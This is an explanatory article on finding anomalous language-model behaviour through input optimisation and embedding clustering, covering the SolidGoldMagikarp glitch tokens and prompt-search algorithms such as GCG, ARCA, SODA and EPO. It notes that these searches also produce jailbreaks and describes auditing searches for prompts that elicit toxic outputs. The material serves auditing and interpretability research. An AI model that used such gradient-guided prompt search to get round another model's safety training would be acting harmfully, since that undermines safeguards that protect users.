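# Finding unusual neural network outputs by input optimisation and clustering

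## What the method looks for and how it began

Input optimisation and clustering are two techniques for finding inputs on which a neural network behaves strangely. In input optimisation, a program starts with a chosen output and changes an input step by step until the network gives that output with high probability. Clustering groups nearby vectors inside the network, so that a researcher can look for odd groups and for members that don't seem to fit their group. Both techniques yield only candidates, and someone still has to test each one on the model for strange behaviour.

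The pairing of input optimisation and clustering became known in February 2023, when Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. The paper described a set of text fragments, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", that OpenAI's GPT models seemed unable to repeat. Rumbelow and Watkins found them while looking for something else, and following how they did so requires some idea of how a language model handles text.

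### From text to a prediction

A language model does not work on letters. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary; for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, it has 50,257 entries. Developers compile the list before they train the model, with an algorithm that merges character sequences occurring often in a sample of text. A common word therefore gets a token to itself, usually with the space in front of it, while a rare word breaks into several pieces. Small differences in the text can change the cut. With no space before it, "rawdownload" is a single GPT-2 token, number 30905, but after a space the tokeniser splits the same letters into " raw" and "download". A reader would hardly notice the difference, yet the model receives different input. (This is also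 why the quotation marks around " SolidGoldMagikarp" enclose a space.)

During training, the model learns an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. In the smallest GPT-2 each vector has 768 numbers, so the vocabulary's embeddings are 50,257 points in a 768-dimensional space, and one can measure the distance between any two.

The embeddings of a prompt then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer recomputes the vector at each position, using the vectors at earlier positions as well, and the intermediate numbers are the network's activations. From the last layer comes a vector h. The model compares h with the output embedding uᵢ of every token i in the vocabulary, by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. That gives each token a score, zᵢ = h · uᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities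 for the next token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens j makes the probabilities add up to one. GPT-2 uses the same vector for a token at the input and at the output, which is called tied embeddings. GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, uses GPT-2's tokens but has separate input and output vectors for each one. To produce text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same reply.

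Suppose a researcher wants the model to continue a prompt with one particular token. The probability of that token depends on every number in the prompt's embeddings. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per number, giving how fast the probability rises when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The researcher shifts all the numbers a little in proportion to their slopes, recomputes the slopes, and repeats, which raises the probability. Training also uses gradients, but to change the model's weights, which input optimisation leaves fixed while it changes the input.

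A cluster is a group of vectors that lie closer to each other than to the rest, and its centroid is their average. Rumbelow and Watkins used the k-means algorithm, which starts with k centroids at random places, assigns each vector to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. There is usually no token exactly at a centroid, but the nearest token can give an idea of what the cluster has in common.

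### Internal and behavioural anomalies

An internal anomaly is an embedding or activation that is unusual compared with the others. A behavioural anomaly is an output that fails a stated test which outputs from ordinary inputs pass. For tokens, the usual test is to ask the model to repeat the token and check whether it does. Clustering finds internal anomalies, but users and developers care about behaviour, and inferring a behavioural anomaly from an internal one is a guess until someone runs the test.

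Unusual embeddings and unusual outputs don't always occur together. An embedding passes through all the network's layers before the model replies, and these can undo whatever was unusual about it. GPT-2's layers, for instance, rescale vectors to a standard size before working on them, so an embedding of unusual length may have little effect on the output. A model can also fail to repeat a token whose embedding is ordinary. When Rumbelow and Watkins tested ChatGPT, it repeated "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics". Such fragments seldom occur outside the words they belong to, and a strong tendency to complete the word is enough to make a model fail the repetition test, even without an unusual embedding. Rumbelow and Watkins classed these tokens as "merely confused" and separated them from the ones that interested them.

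### How the tokens turned up

Rumbelow and Watkins were working at SERI-MATS, a training programme for research on AI safety, on a technique they named prompt generation. They based it on a method for studying image classifiers, in which researchers adjust the pixels of a random picture to maximise the network's score for "goldfish" or "tarantula", then look at the picture to see what the network has learned. In the text version, they fixed a completion and searched for the prompt that made it most probable. Because tokens don't vary smoothly as pixels do, the program searched the continuous space of embeddings while staying close to the embeddings of real tokens.

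This can only work if related tokens are near each other in the embedding space. To check this, the researchers ran k-means on the embeddings. Many of the clusters made sense, and similar ones formed when they restarted the algorithm from other random centroids. They then looked up the token nearest to each centroid to see how it related to the cluster's theme. They found strings like " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", along with what appeared to be control characters. The same few tokens came up in repeated runs. They had no visible connection with the clusters and rarely belonged to the cluster whose centroid they were nearest to.

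The token closest to a centroid can belong to a different cluster because averaging cancels out much of what makes individual tokens differ, so centroids tend to lie nearer the middle of the cloud than the tokens do. A token near the middle can then be closer to a centroid than any of that cluster's members are, but closer still to another centroid, so k-means assigns it to that other cluster. Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that the strange tokens had the shortest embeddings. Many of them turned out to lie close to the centroid of the whole vocabulary.

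They still didn't know what the strings were. A web search produced nothing substantial, so they asked ChatGPT, which repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182", " guiActiveUn" as " reception" and " Smartstocks" as "Followers". These substitutions stayed the same over many regenerations but changed over weeks. " Smartstocks" later came back as "406", and later still ChatGPT stopped after the opening quotation mark, as it did with most tokens of this kind.

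The chatbot changed from week to week and had no temperature setting, so they moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They set the temperature to 0 and put the tokens into twelve differently worded requests to repeat a string. The failures became more varied. Some replies were evasive, such as "I can't hear you." Others replaced the token with another word, so that " DevOnline" became "dog" and "EStreamFrame" became "SpaceEngineers", a different anomalous token. Some spelled out something unrelated letter by letter, such as "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" when the model was asked to repeat "SpaceEngineers". Others were abusive, such as "You're a jerk" in response to "StreamerBot".

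The replies also varied between runs, which temperature 0 should rule out. The prompt with " guiActiveUn" gave "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations had almost the same probability, so tiny rounding errors decided which one the model chose. A commenter replied that in OpenAI's models the probabilities of likely tokens also shifted by around one per cent between calls on ordinary prompts. If so, the anomalous tokens revealed the variation rather than causing it, because a shift that small changes the reply only when two continuations are almost equally probable.

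Models could repeat strings that closely resembled the ones that caused trouble. In Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, Watkins said that an earlier GPT-3 model would have repeated "streamer dot" or "streamer clot" perfectly. When Vice tested ChatGPT, it repeated "TheNitroFan" correctly but returned "182" for "TheNitromeFan". This is good evidence that the fault lay with particular tokens and had little to do with how the string looked, since changing a letter makes the tokeniser split the text differently.

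The clusters and the odd replies came from different models, though. Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-J, whose embeddings anyone can download, and tested them on GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whose embeddings OpenAI had not published. They could do this because all GPT-2 and GPT-3 models share the same 50,257 tokens, as they noted in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023). The geometry of an open model thus helped them find failures in a closed one, but nobody outside OpenAI could check where " SolidGoldMagikarp" lay in GPT-3's own space. Even among the open models, the anomalous tokens' position was inconsistent. In GPT-2-xl, the largest GPT-2, they tend to lie as far from the overall centroid as they can. A common cause in the data is more plausible than a common position, and Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the tokens were in the vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in the text on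 which OpenAI trained the models.

### First reception

The first post was for a time among the ten with the most votes in the history of the forum LessWrong. The press covered it within days; James Felton's *Entering These "Unspeakable" Words Makes ChatGPT Act Strangely, Researchers Find* (2023) appeared on 9 February. By 14 February OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT, although davinci-instruct still gave very strange replies. Watkins had already told Vice that a patch would not fix the underlying problem. Rumbelow worried more generally about models that behave unpredictably after their developers have explicitly trained them to do otherwise.

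Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has written on the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, praised the pair's approach in a comment that others later quoted. He said he had neither checked the work nor compared it with the rest of the field, but he liked that they had used technical tools to find anomalies inside a model, matched them to anomalies on the surface, and were following up what this implied about the inside. He saw in this at least the outer ring of a "security mindset", the habit of asking how a system will break rather than how it will work, and he wanted people who find new kinds of AI breakage to get much more encouragement. Another commenter, puzzled by the post's popularity, took him to mean that people should do a lot of this sort of work, not that the result itself was especially impressive, which seems a fair reading.

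One reader thought such findings should be held back until OpenAI had called its models reliable, so that the company could not patch the known cases first. The reply was that the models were already public, so there was no reason to keep quiet about how to break them.

Others did not see why the finding had drawn so much attention. One commenter passed on a colleague's view that it was an instance of hubness, in which a few points in a high-dimensional space are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Researchers on music retrieval had run into this years earlier, when a Joni Mitchell recording kept turning up in their search results for no apparent reason. The explanation fits the geometry well, because a token near the middle of the cloud will be the nearest neighbour of many centroids, whatever the token is. Later research also supports the warning that such neighbours can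 be meaningless. Nielsen and Macocco (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, found that the hubs in next-token prediction are useful, frequent tokens, but that other distance comparisons between a language model's internal vectors do produce nuisance hubs.

Hubness does not explain the behaviour. ChatGPT could not repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", whereas nobody suggested that anything was wrong with the Joni Mitchell recording. The objection is therefore valid against treating closeness to a centroid as a fault in itself, but not against the repetition test. A more specific criticism was that the clustering results were an artefact of GPT-2's tied embeddings and would not carry over to GPT-3. Outsiders could not settle this for GPT-3. But GPT-J does not tie its embeddings, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is still among the five tokens nearest to its overall centroid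 (excluding padding tokens), so tying cannot be the full explanation.

A later review of the post on LessWrong responded to the criticism that the effect was unremarkable. The reviewer agreed that it no longer surprises anyone who knows the mechanism, but suspected that this was hindsight, because nobody had predicted these replies beforehand and other failures might look just as obvious after they happened.

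The tokens were also useful almost immediately for identifying the base models behind several of OpenAI's "Instruct" models, which OpenAI had not made clear. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes an experiment that prompted Instruct and base models with the strange tokens and compared the replies. The quirks evidently survived the further training, because an Instruct model's aberrant replies correlated with those of its base model. This correlation was enough to match several pairs.

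### The steps in order

In the 2023 work the optimisation supplied the occasion and the clustering supplied the first candidates. The procedure that has grown up around the two techniques runs like this:

1. Choose a model whose weights are open to inspection. If the model of interest is closed, choose an open one with the same vocabulary.
2. Optimise inputs towards chosen outputs, and note any token or prompt that works for no visible reason.
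3. Cluster the embeddings, or the activations that a set of inputs produces, and list the vectors and groups that stand out.
4. Put each candidate to a stated behavioural test in the model of interest, in several wordings and next to ordinary tokens.
5. Trace each confirmed anomaly to its cause and, where possible, repair it.
6. Extend the search from the candidates to the whole vocabulary, at a cost in queries that one can afford.
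7. Run the same search on a model in which somebody has deliberately planted a fault, and count how often it finds the fault.

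## Optimising an input towards a chosen output

To optimise an input x towards a target output y, a program minimises a loss:

L(x) = −log p(y | x) + λR(x)

The first term falls as the probability of y rises. If y is several tokens long, log p(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given x and the tokens before it. R(x) is a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows as x looks less like a real input. If λ is zero, the program may return any input that makes y likely, even one that looks nothing like a real input. To find out what a particular neuron responds to, a researcher can replace log p(y | x) with that neuron's activation. Some methods for searching a vocabulary use the entropy of the model's prediction instead.

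### Pictures of what a classifier detects

Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, where they call it feature visualisation or activation maximisation. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune relate it to how neuroscientists study a brain cell by looking for the stimuli that make it fire most strongly. With an artificial network, researchers don't have to try stimuli one by one, because they can use the gradient to work out how to change all the pixels at once.

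Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, started from random noise and shifted all the pixels slightly in the direction that raised the target's value, repeating this 2,560 times. The target can be one neuron, a channel (the same detector applied at every position in the image) or a class such as "goldfish". For a class, one can maximise either the score zᵢ or the probability pᵢ. The denominator of pᵢ includes every class's score, so optimisation can raise the probability of "goldfish" by lowering the other classes' scores, without making the image look like a goldfish. Olah and colleagues got better pictures from the raw score, though they thought probabilities might simply be harder to optimise.

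Without a penalty, the procedure produces fine-grained noise to which the network responds strongly, rather than recognisable pictures. This seems to be partly because many classifiers have layers that move across the image in jumps of several pixels, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Blurring the picture at each step suppresses the noise, but it also blurs real edges. Olah and colleagues had more success by randomly shifting the picture by up to 16 pixels, rotating it by up to five degrees and rescaling it slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survived these changes could build up. One can also restrict the search to pictures that a second network, trained to generate realistic images, can produce. These look the most lifelike, but it is hard to tell which parts reflect the classifier and which the generator.

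The pictures can show that a network has learned something other than what its developers intended. Rumbelow and Watkins gave a hypothetical example in which the optimised picture for "goldfish" showed only water. The classifier would then have learned to detect the places where goldfish live, and would probably label any picture of water as a goldfish. Ordinary test photographs might not reveal this, since most photographs of goldfish contain water.

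A single picture can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Olah and colleagues optimised a picture to activate one neuron, and the result had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron responded to the top of a dog's head. They then optimised several pictures at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and the neuron seemed to respond to the texture of fur instead. Photographs from the dataset supported this. One that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, so a single picture could not have shown everything that activated it.

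### Why text is harder

An image is still an image if one pixel becomes one per cent brighter, whereas there is no token one per cent of the way from " dog" to " cat". The gradient shows how to change the numbers in a token's embedding, but almost any such change produces a vector that belongs to no token, so nobody can type it into a model.

GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, which is too many to try, and even testing every replacement at one position takes more than 50,000 runs of the model. A program can instead adjust the embeddings freely and convert them to tokens later, or use real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to guess which replacements to test. People also use both kinds of algorithm to write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

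### Moving through the space between tokens

An example with embeddings of only two numbers shows how both approaches work. Suppose the loss is

L = −2x + y + 0.5(x² + y²)

and the prompt is a single token at (0, 0), where the loss is 0. The other tokens in this tiny vocabulary are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3). The slopes are −2 + x in the x direction and 1 + y in the y direction. A program that moves against the slopes by half their size goes from (0, 0) to (1, −0.5), then to (1.5, −0.75), and approaches (2, −1), where the loss reaches its minimum of −2.5. There is no token at (2, −1). The nearest one is (1, 0), where the loss is −1.5, so the program loses part of its gain when it converts the result to a token.

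In a real model this conversion can lose much more, because the program has to convert every position of the prompt and each embedding has hundreds of dimensions or more. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, cite earlier work in which the optimised embeddings activated a neuron strongly but the nearest real tokens hardly activated it. A search may therefore reach a very low loss without finding a prompt that anyone could type.

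This is why Rumbelow and Watkins kept the embeddings close to real tokens. The simplest way is to add a penalty that grows with the distance to the nearest token. In the toy example, the penalty is half the squared distance times a weight w. With w = 1, the point leaves (0, 0), comes closer to (1, 0) than to its starting token, and settles at (1.5, −0.5), which converts to the right token. With w = 9, it stops at (0.2, −0.1), which converts back to the starting token. The weight therefore has to be large enough to keep the point near a token but small enough to let it reach a different one.

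PEZ, a method from 2023, avoids the penalty. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. The program keeps a freely moving vector for each position. At every step it finds the real token nearest to each vector, runs the model on those tokens, and computes the slopes there. It then applies these slopes to the free vectors, so that many small changes can add up until a different token becomes the nearest. In the toy example, the slopes at (0, 0) take the free vector to (1, −0.5), whose nearest token is (1, 0). From then on the program uses the slopes at (1, 0). The free vector keeps drifting away, but (1, 0) remains the nearest token, so the program returns it. Because the model only processes embeddings of real tokens, PEZ can't report a success that depends on an embedding between tokens.

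### Guessing which token to swap in

The alternative is to change one token at a time. Let e be the embedding of the current token at some position and g the gradient of the loss there. For another token with embedding e′, the program estimates the new loss as

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + g · (e′ − e)

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the slope of the loss stays constant from e to e′. Since g is the same for every candidate, a single matrix multiplication gives the estimate for the whole vocabulary. HotFlip (2018) introduced this estimate for text, and AutoPrompt (2020) built on it. As Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, these methods use the estimate only to rank the tokens. They then run the model on the k best candidates, keep the one with the lowest true loss and move to another position.

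In the toy example the gradient at (0, 0) is (−2, 1). The estimates compare with the true changes as follows:

| Candidate token | Estimated change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −2 | −1.5 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | +1.5 |
| (3, 3) | −3 | +6 |

The estimate ranks (3, 3) first, although it is the worst token. The estimate leaves out the curvature of the loss, here 0.5(x² + y²), which is half the squared distance from the current token. This causes an error of 0.5 for each of the two near tokens, which doesn't change their order, but an error of 9 for (3, 3). In a language model the curvature is less regular, but the error still tends to grow with distance, and tokens in an embedding space are rarely close together. The exact check on the k best candidates would correct the mistake here if k were at least 2. If k were 1, the program would test only (3, 3), reject it and miss the improvement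 at (1, 0).

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how good the gradient's estimate is on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They tested greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used algorithm of this kind. It draws random candidates from the best-ranked tokens at random positions, runs the model on all of them and keeps the best. They took prompts that GCG had passed through on earlier runs, drew new candidates from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens and noted which ones were real improvements. Within that range, a token's rank was a poor predictor of whether it would help, though the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. They also drew candidates from the model's next-token predictions, without using the gradient. Many of these were improvements despite having poor gradient ranks, and the improvements ranked at the very bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting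 tokens.

This is a serious weakness in a search for anomalous tokens. If the estimate systematically undervalues some kinds of token, it could also undervalue the anomalous ones, and a program that relies on it would then never test them.

### Searching for the prompt and the output together

So far the target has been a fixed output. Often, though, an auditor knows only what kind of output would be a fault, for example a toxic sentence in reply to a harmless prompt. Jones and colleagues designed an algorithm called ARCA for this case. It searches for a prompt x and an output o at the same time and maximises

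φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

Here φ scores how well the pair fits the fault, and the second term favours pairs where the model is likely to produce o from x. The model should return o at temperature 0, but that is a yes-or-no condition and has no gradient. The probability is a good substitute because, if p(o | x) is above one half, each token of o must have a probability above one half given x and the tokens before it, so the model will choose it. In practice the model often returned o at much lower probabilities.

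ARCA goes through the prompt and the output, updating one token at a time. For an output token, the ordinary gradient is misleading because it reflects only how that token affects later ones, not how likely the model is to write the token itself. The gradient of log p(o | x) is therefore zero for the last output token. ARCA instead calculates the token's own probability exactly, which takes only one run of the model for the whole vocabulary, and uses a gradient to estimate the rest of the objective.

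ARCA also improves the estimate itself by averaging the gradients at several random tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current token. In the toy example, the average over all four tokens is (−1, 2), which gives scores of −1 for (1, 0), 0 for the current token, +2 for (0, 1) and +3 for (3, 3). These scores are in the right order, and the program uses only their order, so it doesn't matter that they don't predict the loss accurately.

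Jones and colleagues tested this on GPT-2-large and GPT-J. They took 992 comments of one to three tokens that human annotators had judged toxic, and searched for prompts of two to eight tokens that would make the model write them. The prompt could not contain any token of the output, since the program might otherwise have just copied it. All the methods failed more often than they succeeded on three-token comments. Some of these comments may be impossible to produce with any prompt, so they also calculated the success rate on only the comments for which at least one run of any method had found a prompt. For three-token outputs from GPT-2, this rate was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA, a method that optimises a continuous mixture of tokens.

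A second test used the names of the 100 US senators. On GPT-2, ARCA found a working prompt in 72% of runs and AutoPrompt in 58%. When the prompt could contain only lower-case tokens, the rates fell to 55% and 30%. The restriction was useful because many of the nonsensical prompts were lists of capitalised words. Some prompts showed errors in what the model had learned. For example, GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas.

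ARCA outperformed AutoPrompt most when the output was not fixed in advance. Jones and colleagues looked for harmless prompts with toxic completions, and for French or German prompts that the model continued in English. ARCA found examples of both, and AutoPrompt found none that met the conditions. Some of the results carried over from GPT-2 to the larger GPT-3. Of 100 three-token prompts that made GPT-2 write a toxic two-token comment, about half gave the same first token in GPT-3, and a fifth gave something toxic. Anomalous tokens transferred better between these models, but the models share a vocabulary, whereas an optimised prompt depends on one model's particular weights.

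A failed search is hard to interpret, because either no prompt produces the output or the algorithm missed one that does. An output that no prompt can elicit would itself be an anomaly, and the tokens that GPT models could not repeat look like candidates. But ARCA's failures on three-token comments could equally be due to the algorithm. The adjusted success rate doesn't settle the question, because it leaves out the comments that no search reached.

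### Recovering the exact input

ARCA succeeds if it finds any prompt that produces the chosen output. Skapars and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the method must recover the exact input someone used to produce a given output. This test shows how much an output reveals about its input, and how often an optimised prompt is only one of many that would produce the same output.

Their algorithm, SODA, searches continuously over mixtures of tokens instead of free embeddings. For each position, it keeps one number per token in the vocabulary and converts these numbers to weights that add up to one. The model then receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. All the weights start equal. After every gradient step, SODA picks the token with the greatest weight at each position and checks whether the prompt made of these tokens reproduces the output, so it can stop long before each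 mixture becomes a single token. It also shrinks all the numbers towards zero at each step, clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients every 50 steps, and restarts from random values every 1,500 steps.

Skapars and colleagues tested SODA on inputs of one to ten random tokens to TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. Given the model's full list of probabilities for one next token, SODA recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly. It recovered 20.0% without the shrinking and 44.2% without the resets. A plain gradient search over embeddings recovered 24.6%, and the competing methods did worse than that. The best of them, PIA, which penalises the distance to the nearest tokens and then tries single swaps, recovered 19.7%. Of the older methods, PEZ recovered 14.1%, GCG 11.8% and ARCA 10.1%, although Skapars and colleagues adapted all three to the task and gave GCG and ARCA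 about the same computing time as SODA.

The success rate falls quickly as the input gets longer. For each model, the table gives the percentage of random inputs that SODA recovered exactly:

| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100.0 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2, 85M parameters | 99.3 | 93.7 | 29.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B parameters | 99.7 | 92.2 | 32.9 | 0.3 |
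| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B parameters | 93.2 | 67.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B parameters | 93.8 | 42.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

The larger GPT-2 is about as easy to invert as the smaller one. The Qwen models are harder, probably in part because their vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, three times as many as GPT-2's. Natural text is easier to recover than random tokens. On TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 87.6% of inputs taken from Reddit comments and 95.7% of inputs taken from children's stories similar to the model's training data. With 100 different starts, it recovered some natural sentences of up to 17 tokens.

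All these rates assume access to the model's probabilities. When SODA had only the text of the reply, 25 tokens long, its rate on TinyStories-33M fell from 79.5% to 3.6%, and no other method did better. The rate fell because many inputs lead to the same text. Using original inputs of at most three tokens, Skapars and colleagues counted how often SODA found an input that reproduced the output but was not the original. Such inputs made up 98.2% of the matches when the output was one token long, 48.8% at ten tokens, 15.0% at 25, and none at 50. When SODA had the full probabilities, there were none even for a single output token. This agrees with a theoretical result that different inputs to a language model give different internal representations. The probabilities contain the information about the input, but most of it is lost when the program picks one token and discards the rest.

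When an auditor optimises a prompt towards one chosen token, almost every prompt that produces the token is the wrong one. The prompt the search finds is one example of what produces the token, but it doesn't show what normally produces it. A second search will probably return a different prompt.

### Readable prompts and internal features

Optimised prompts are often gibberish, because the loss contains nothing that favours ordinary language. Thompson and colleagues addressed this with evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), an extension of GCG. For a prompt t of n tokens, EPO maximises

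f(t) − (λ/n) Σᵢ H(t, i)

where f is the activation or output score to be raised, and H(t, i) is the negative log-probability that a language model gives to the i-th token after the ones before it. The average of these terms is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. Because the best value of λ differs from one target to another, EPO keeps eight prompts at once, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. At every step it makes 32 variants of each prompt by gradient-guided swaps, and for each λ it keeps whichever of the 256 variants is best. The result is a series of prompts from readable to extreme.

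For the target "dog" in Pythia-12B, a model from EleutherAI, the most readable prompt was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a". The token "dog" was not the most likely next token after this prompt, but it became so when EPO changed the final "a" to "your". Some less readable prompts began "canine not running", and the least readable began "canine reading Bh triv" and continued with stray punctuation. Its perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, was about 18,800, compared with 72 for the most readable prompt. Thompson and colleagues had excluded every token containing "dog" from the prompts because EPO otherwise tended to repeat the word.

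Most of the later work on language models targets internal features rather than output tokens. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction (or latent) stands for one recognisable pattern in the text. To find out what that pattern is, researchers usually run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages that activate the latent most. Optimisation can also find activating inputs that the text doesn't contain. One neuron in Pythia-12B responded to "for example" and "i.e.", and optimisation with EPO showed that it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple", and more strongly to "i.e. for example" than to either phrase alone.

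In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested this on 205 latents from two open models, counting only prompts whose cross-entropy was roughly in the range of human writing. EPO activated the latent more strongly than the best passage from the training text in 95% of cases, and more strongly than prompts by GPT-4o in 97%, even though GPT-4o had seen a description of the latent and examples of what activated it. In one case, optimisation revealed that the published description was misleading and the latent mostly responded to the number "1", which GPT-4o missed. Graham and colleagues also improved EPO by having another language model occasionally rewrite its prompts. The version in which a model filled in the text around the most active tokens beat plain EPO on 60% of latents. Such rewriting changes several tokens at once, which helps when no single swap improves the prompt.

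Researchers disagree about whether readable prompts are worth the effort. In *ContextBench*, Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat GCG on 92% of latents, while Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO on 63% of 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B. These results are compatible because Graham and colleagues excluded prompts that were not fluent enough, which removed most of GCG's, while Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations and took the best of six GCG runs. So EPO is better when the prompt must be readable, and several independent GCG runs are better when only a strong activation matters.

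Cardoso and colleagues also tested whether adding a fluency penalty to GCG makes its prompts more informative. Stronger penalties led to lower activations. Three raters, one of whom was an author, then judged how clearly the prompts for 60 latents showed the pattern behind each latent. A moderate penalty made no significant difference to clarity. Prompts with higher activations tended to be clearer, and most of the GCG prompts that beat the best dataset passage were easy to interpret, even though nothing had forced them to be fluent. The team's own algorithm, ADAPT, which finds good starting prompts before swapping tokens, got higher ratings and beat GCG on 70% of latents. ADAPT does use a fluency penalty, but the penalty only becomes strong late in the run.

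A fluency penalty is probably harmful for finding anomalous tokens. It favours tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and a token that hardly ever occurred in training will have a very low probability in almost every context. The results of Skapars and colleagues fit this. The penalty raised SODA's recovery rate on children's stories from 95.7% to 98.1%, but lowered it on random tokens from 79.5% to 75.3%.

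### Setting up a search and reading the result

The target needs the most thought, because the search optimises only what the loss measures. When Jones and colleagues used a neural network to score toxicity, ARCA found text that the network scored as toxic but that wasn't, so they switched to a simpler score that adds up a value for each token. In a test by Graham and colleagues, EPO had to rewrite one sentence of a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that experts would find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". It produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense. The loss was low, but the sentence had nothing to do with the plan being hasty. Checking a few results before running hundreds of searches will usually reveal this kind of flaw in the target.

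The starting point also affects the result. Cardoso and colleagues started GCG from model-generated text and from random tokens, and the generated text led to a higher activation in 62% of cases. Runs from the same starting prompt also differed, and the gap between the best and worst was typically a fifth of the highest activation in the dataset. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on one neuron from 60 different random prompts, and the highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Activations below 5 in that neuron came from many kinds of unrelated text, while those above 5 nearly always came from phrases to do with examples. A single run that reached only 2.4 would therefore have given the wrong idea of what the neuron does.

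Such differences arise because the program stops at a local minimum, a prompt that no single swap can improve even though much better prompts exist. The simplest remedy is more restarts. EPO restarts by discarding all but one of its prompts every 30 steps, while ADAPT keeps separate groups of prompts so that one early success doesn't displace all the others. The number of restarts needed depends on the target, but if the best result keeps improving with each new run, more are needed.

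Most of these programs also need the length of the prompt in advance. A short prompt may not be able to contain the pattern, and each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by the size of the vocabulary. When Skapars and colleagues gave SODA the wrong length, it never found a match, so an auditor who doesn't know the length has to repeat the search for each possible length. This can take a long time, since a full run of 100,000 steps on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 25 minutes for a single input.

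A strange token in an optimised prompt may be responsible for the effect, or it may be left over from the random start, so its presence alone is not a sign of an anomaly. To distinguish these cases, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 other tokens at each position and measured how far the activation fell. The effect depended on the exact token if every replacement reduced the activation sharply, but the token was not essential if some replacement left the activation almost unchanged. A strange token is worth putting to a behavioural test if the effect depends on it and it turns up again when the search starts from other prompts.

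## Clustering token embeddings and reading the clusters

Input optimisation finds an anomalous token only if that token helps produce the chosen target. Clustering can cover every token without a target and without running the model, because it uses only the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per token. In GPT-J, this table has 50,257 rows and 4,096 columns.

### From the matrix to a list of candidates

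K-means divides the rows x₁, x₂, … into k groups and tries to make this sum small:

J = Σᵢ |xᵢ − cᵢ|²

Here cᵢ is the centroid of the group that contains token i. Assigning each token to its nearest centroid never raises J. Moving a centroid to the average of its members never raises J either, because the average minimises the sum of squared distances to them. The program therefore always stops, but the final grouping depends on the random start, and another start may give a lower J.

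The usual way to see what the tokens in a cluster have in common is to print the members closest to its centroid. Rumbelow and Watkins instead searched the whole vocabulary for the token nearest to each centroid, which is how they came across the anomalies. Listing members would have shown ordinary tokens in almost every cluster. The strange tokens did tend to gather in a few clusters of their own, but finding those would have required reading through the clusters one by one.

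### Why one token is nearest to many centroids

For any cluster, the distances obey an exact rule. The members' average squared distance from the overall centre equals the squared distance from the cluster's centroid to that centre, plus the members' average squared distance from their own centroid. (The cross terms cancel because the members' deviations from their centroid add up to zero.)

Suppose the tokens lie about 1.00 from the overall centre, as most do in GPT-J, and a cluster's centroid lies 0.44 from it. The cluster's members are then about 0.90 from their centroid, since 0.44² + 0.90² ≈ 1.00². A token at the overall centre is only 0.44 from the centroid, about half as far. If all the clusters have similar proportions, that token is nearer to every centroid than any of the cluster's own members. The figures 0.44 and 0.90 are illustrative, but a typical member is closer to the centroid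 than the central token is only if the centroid is more than 0.71 from the overall centre, which requires the cluster's members to be very similar to one another.

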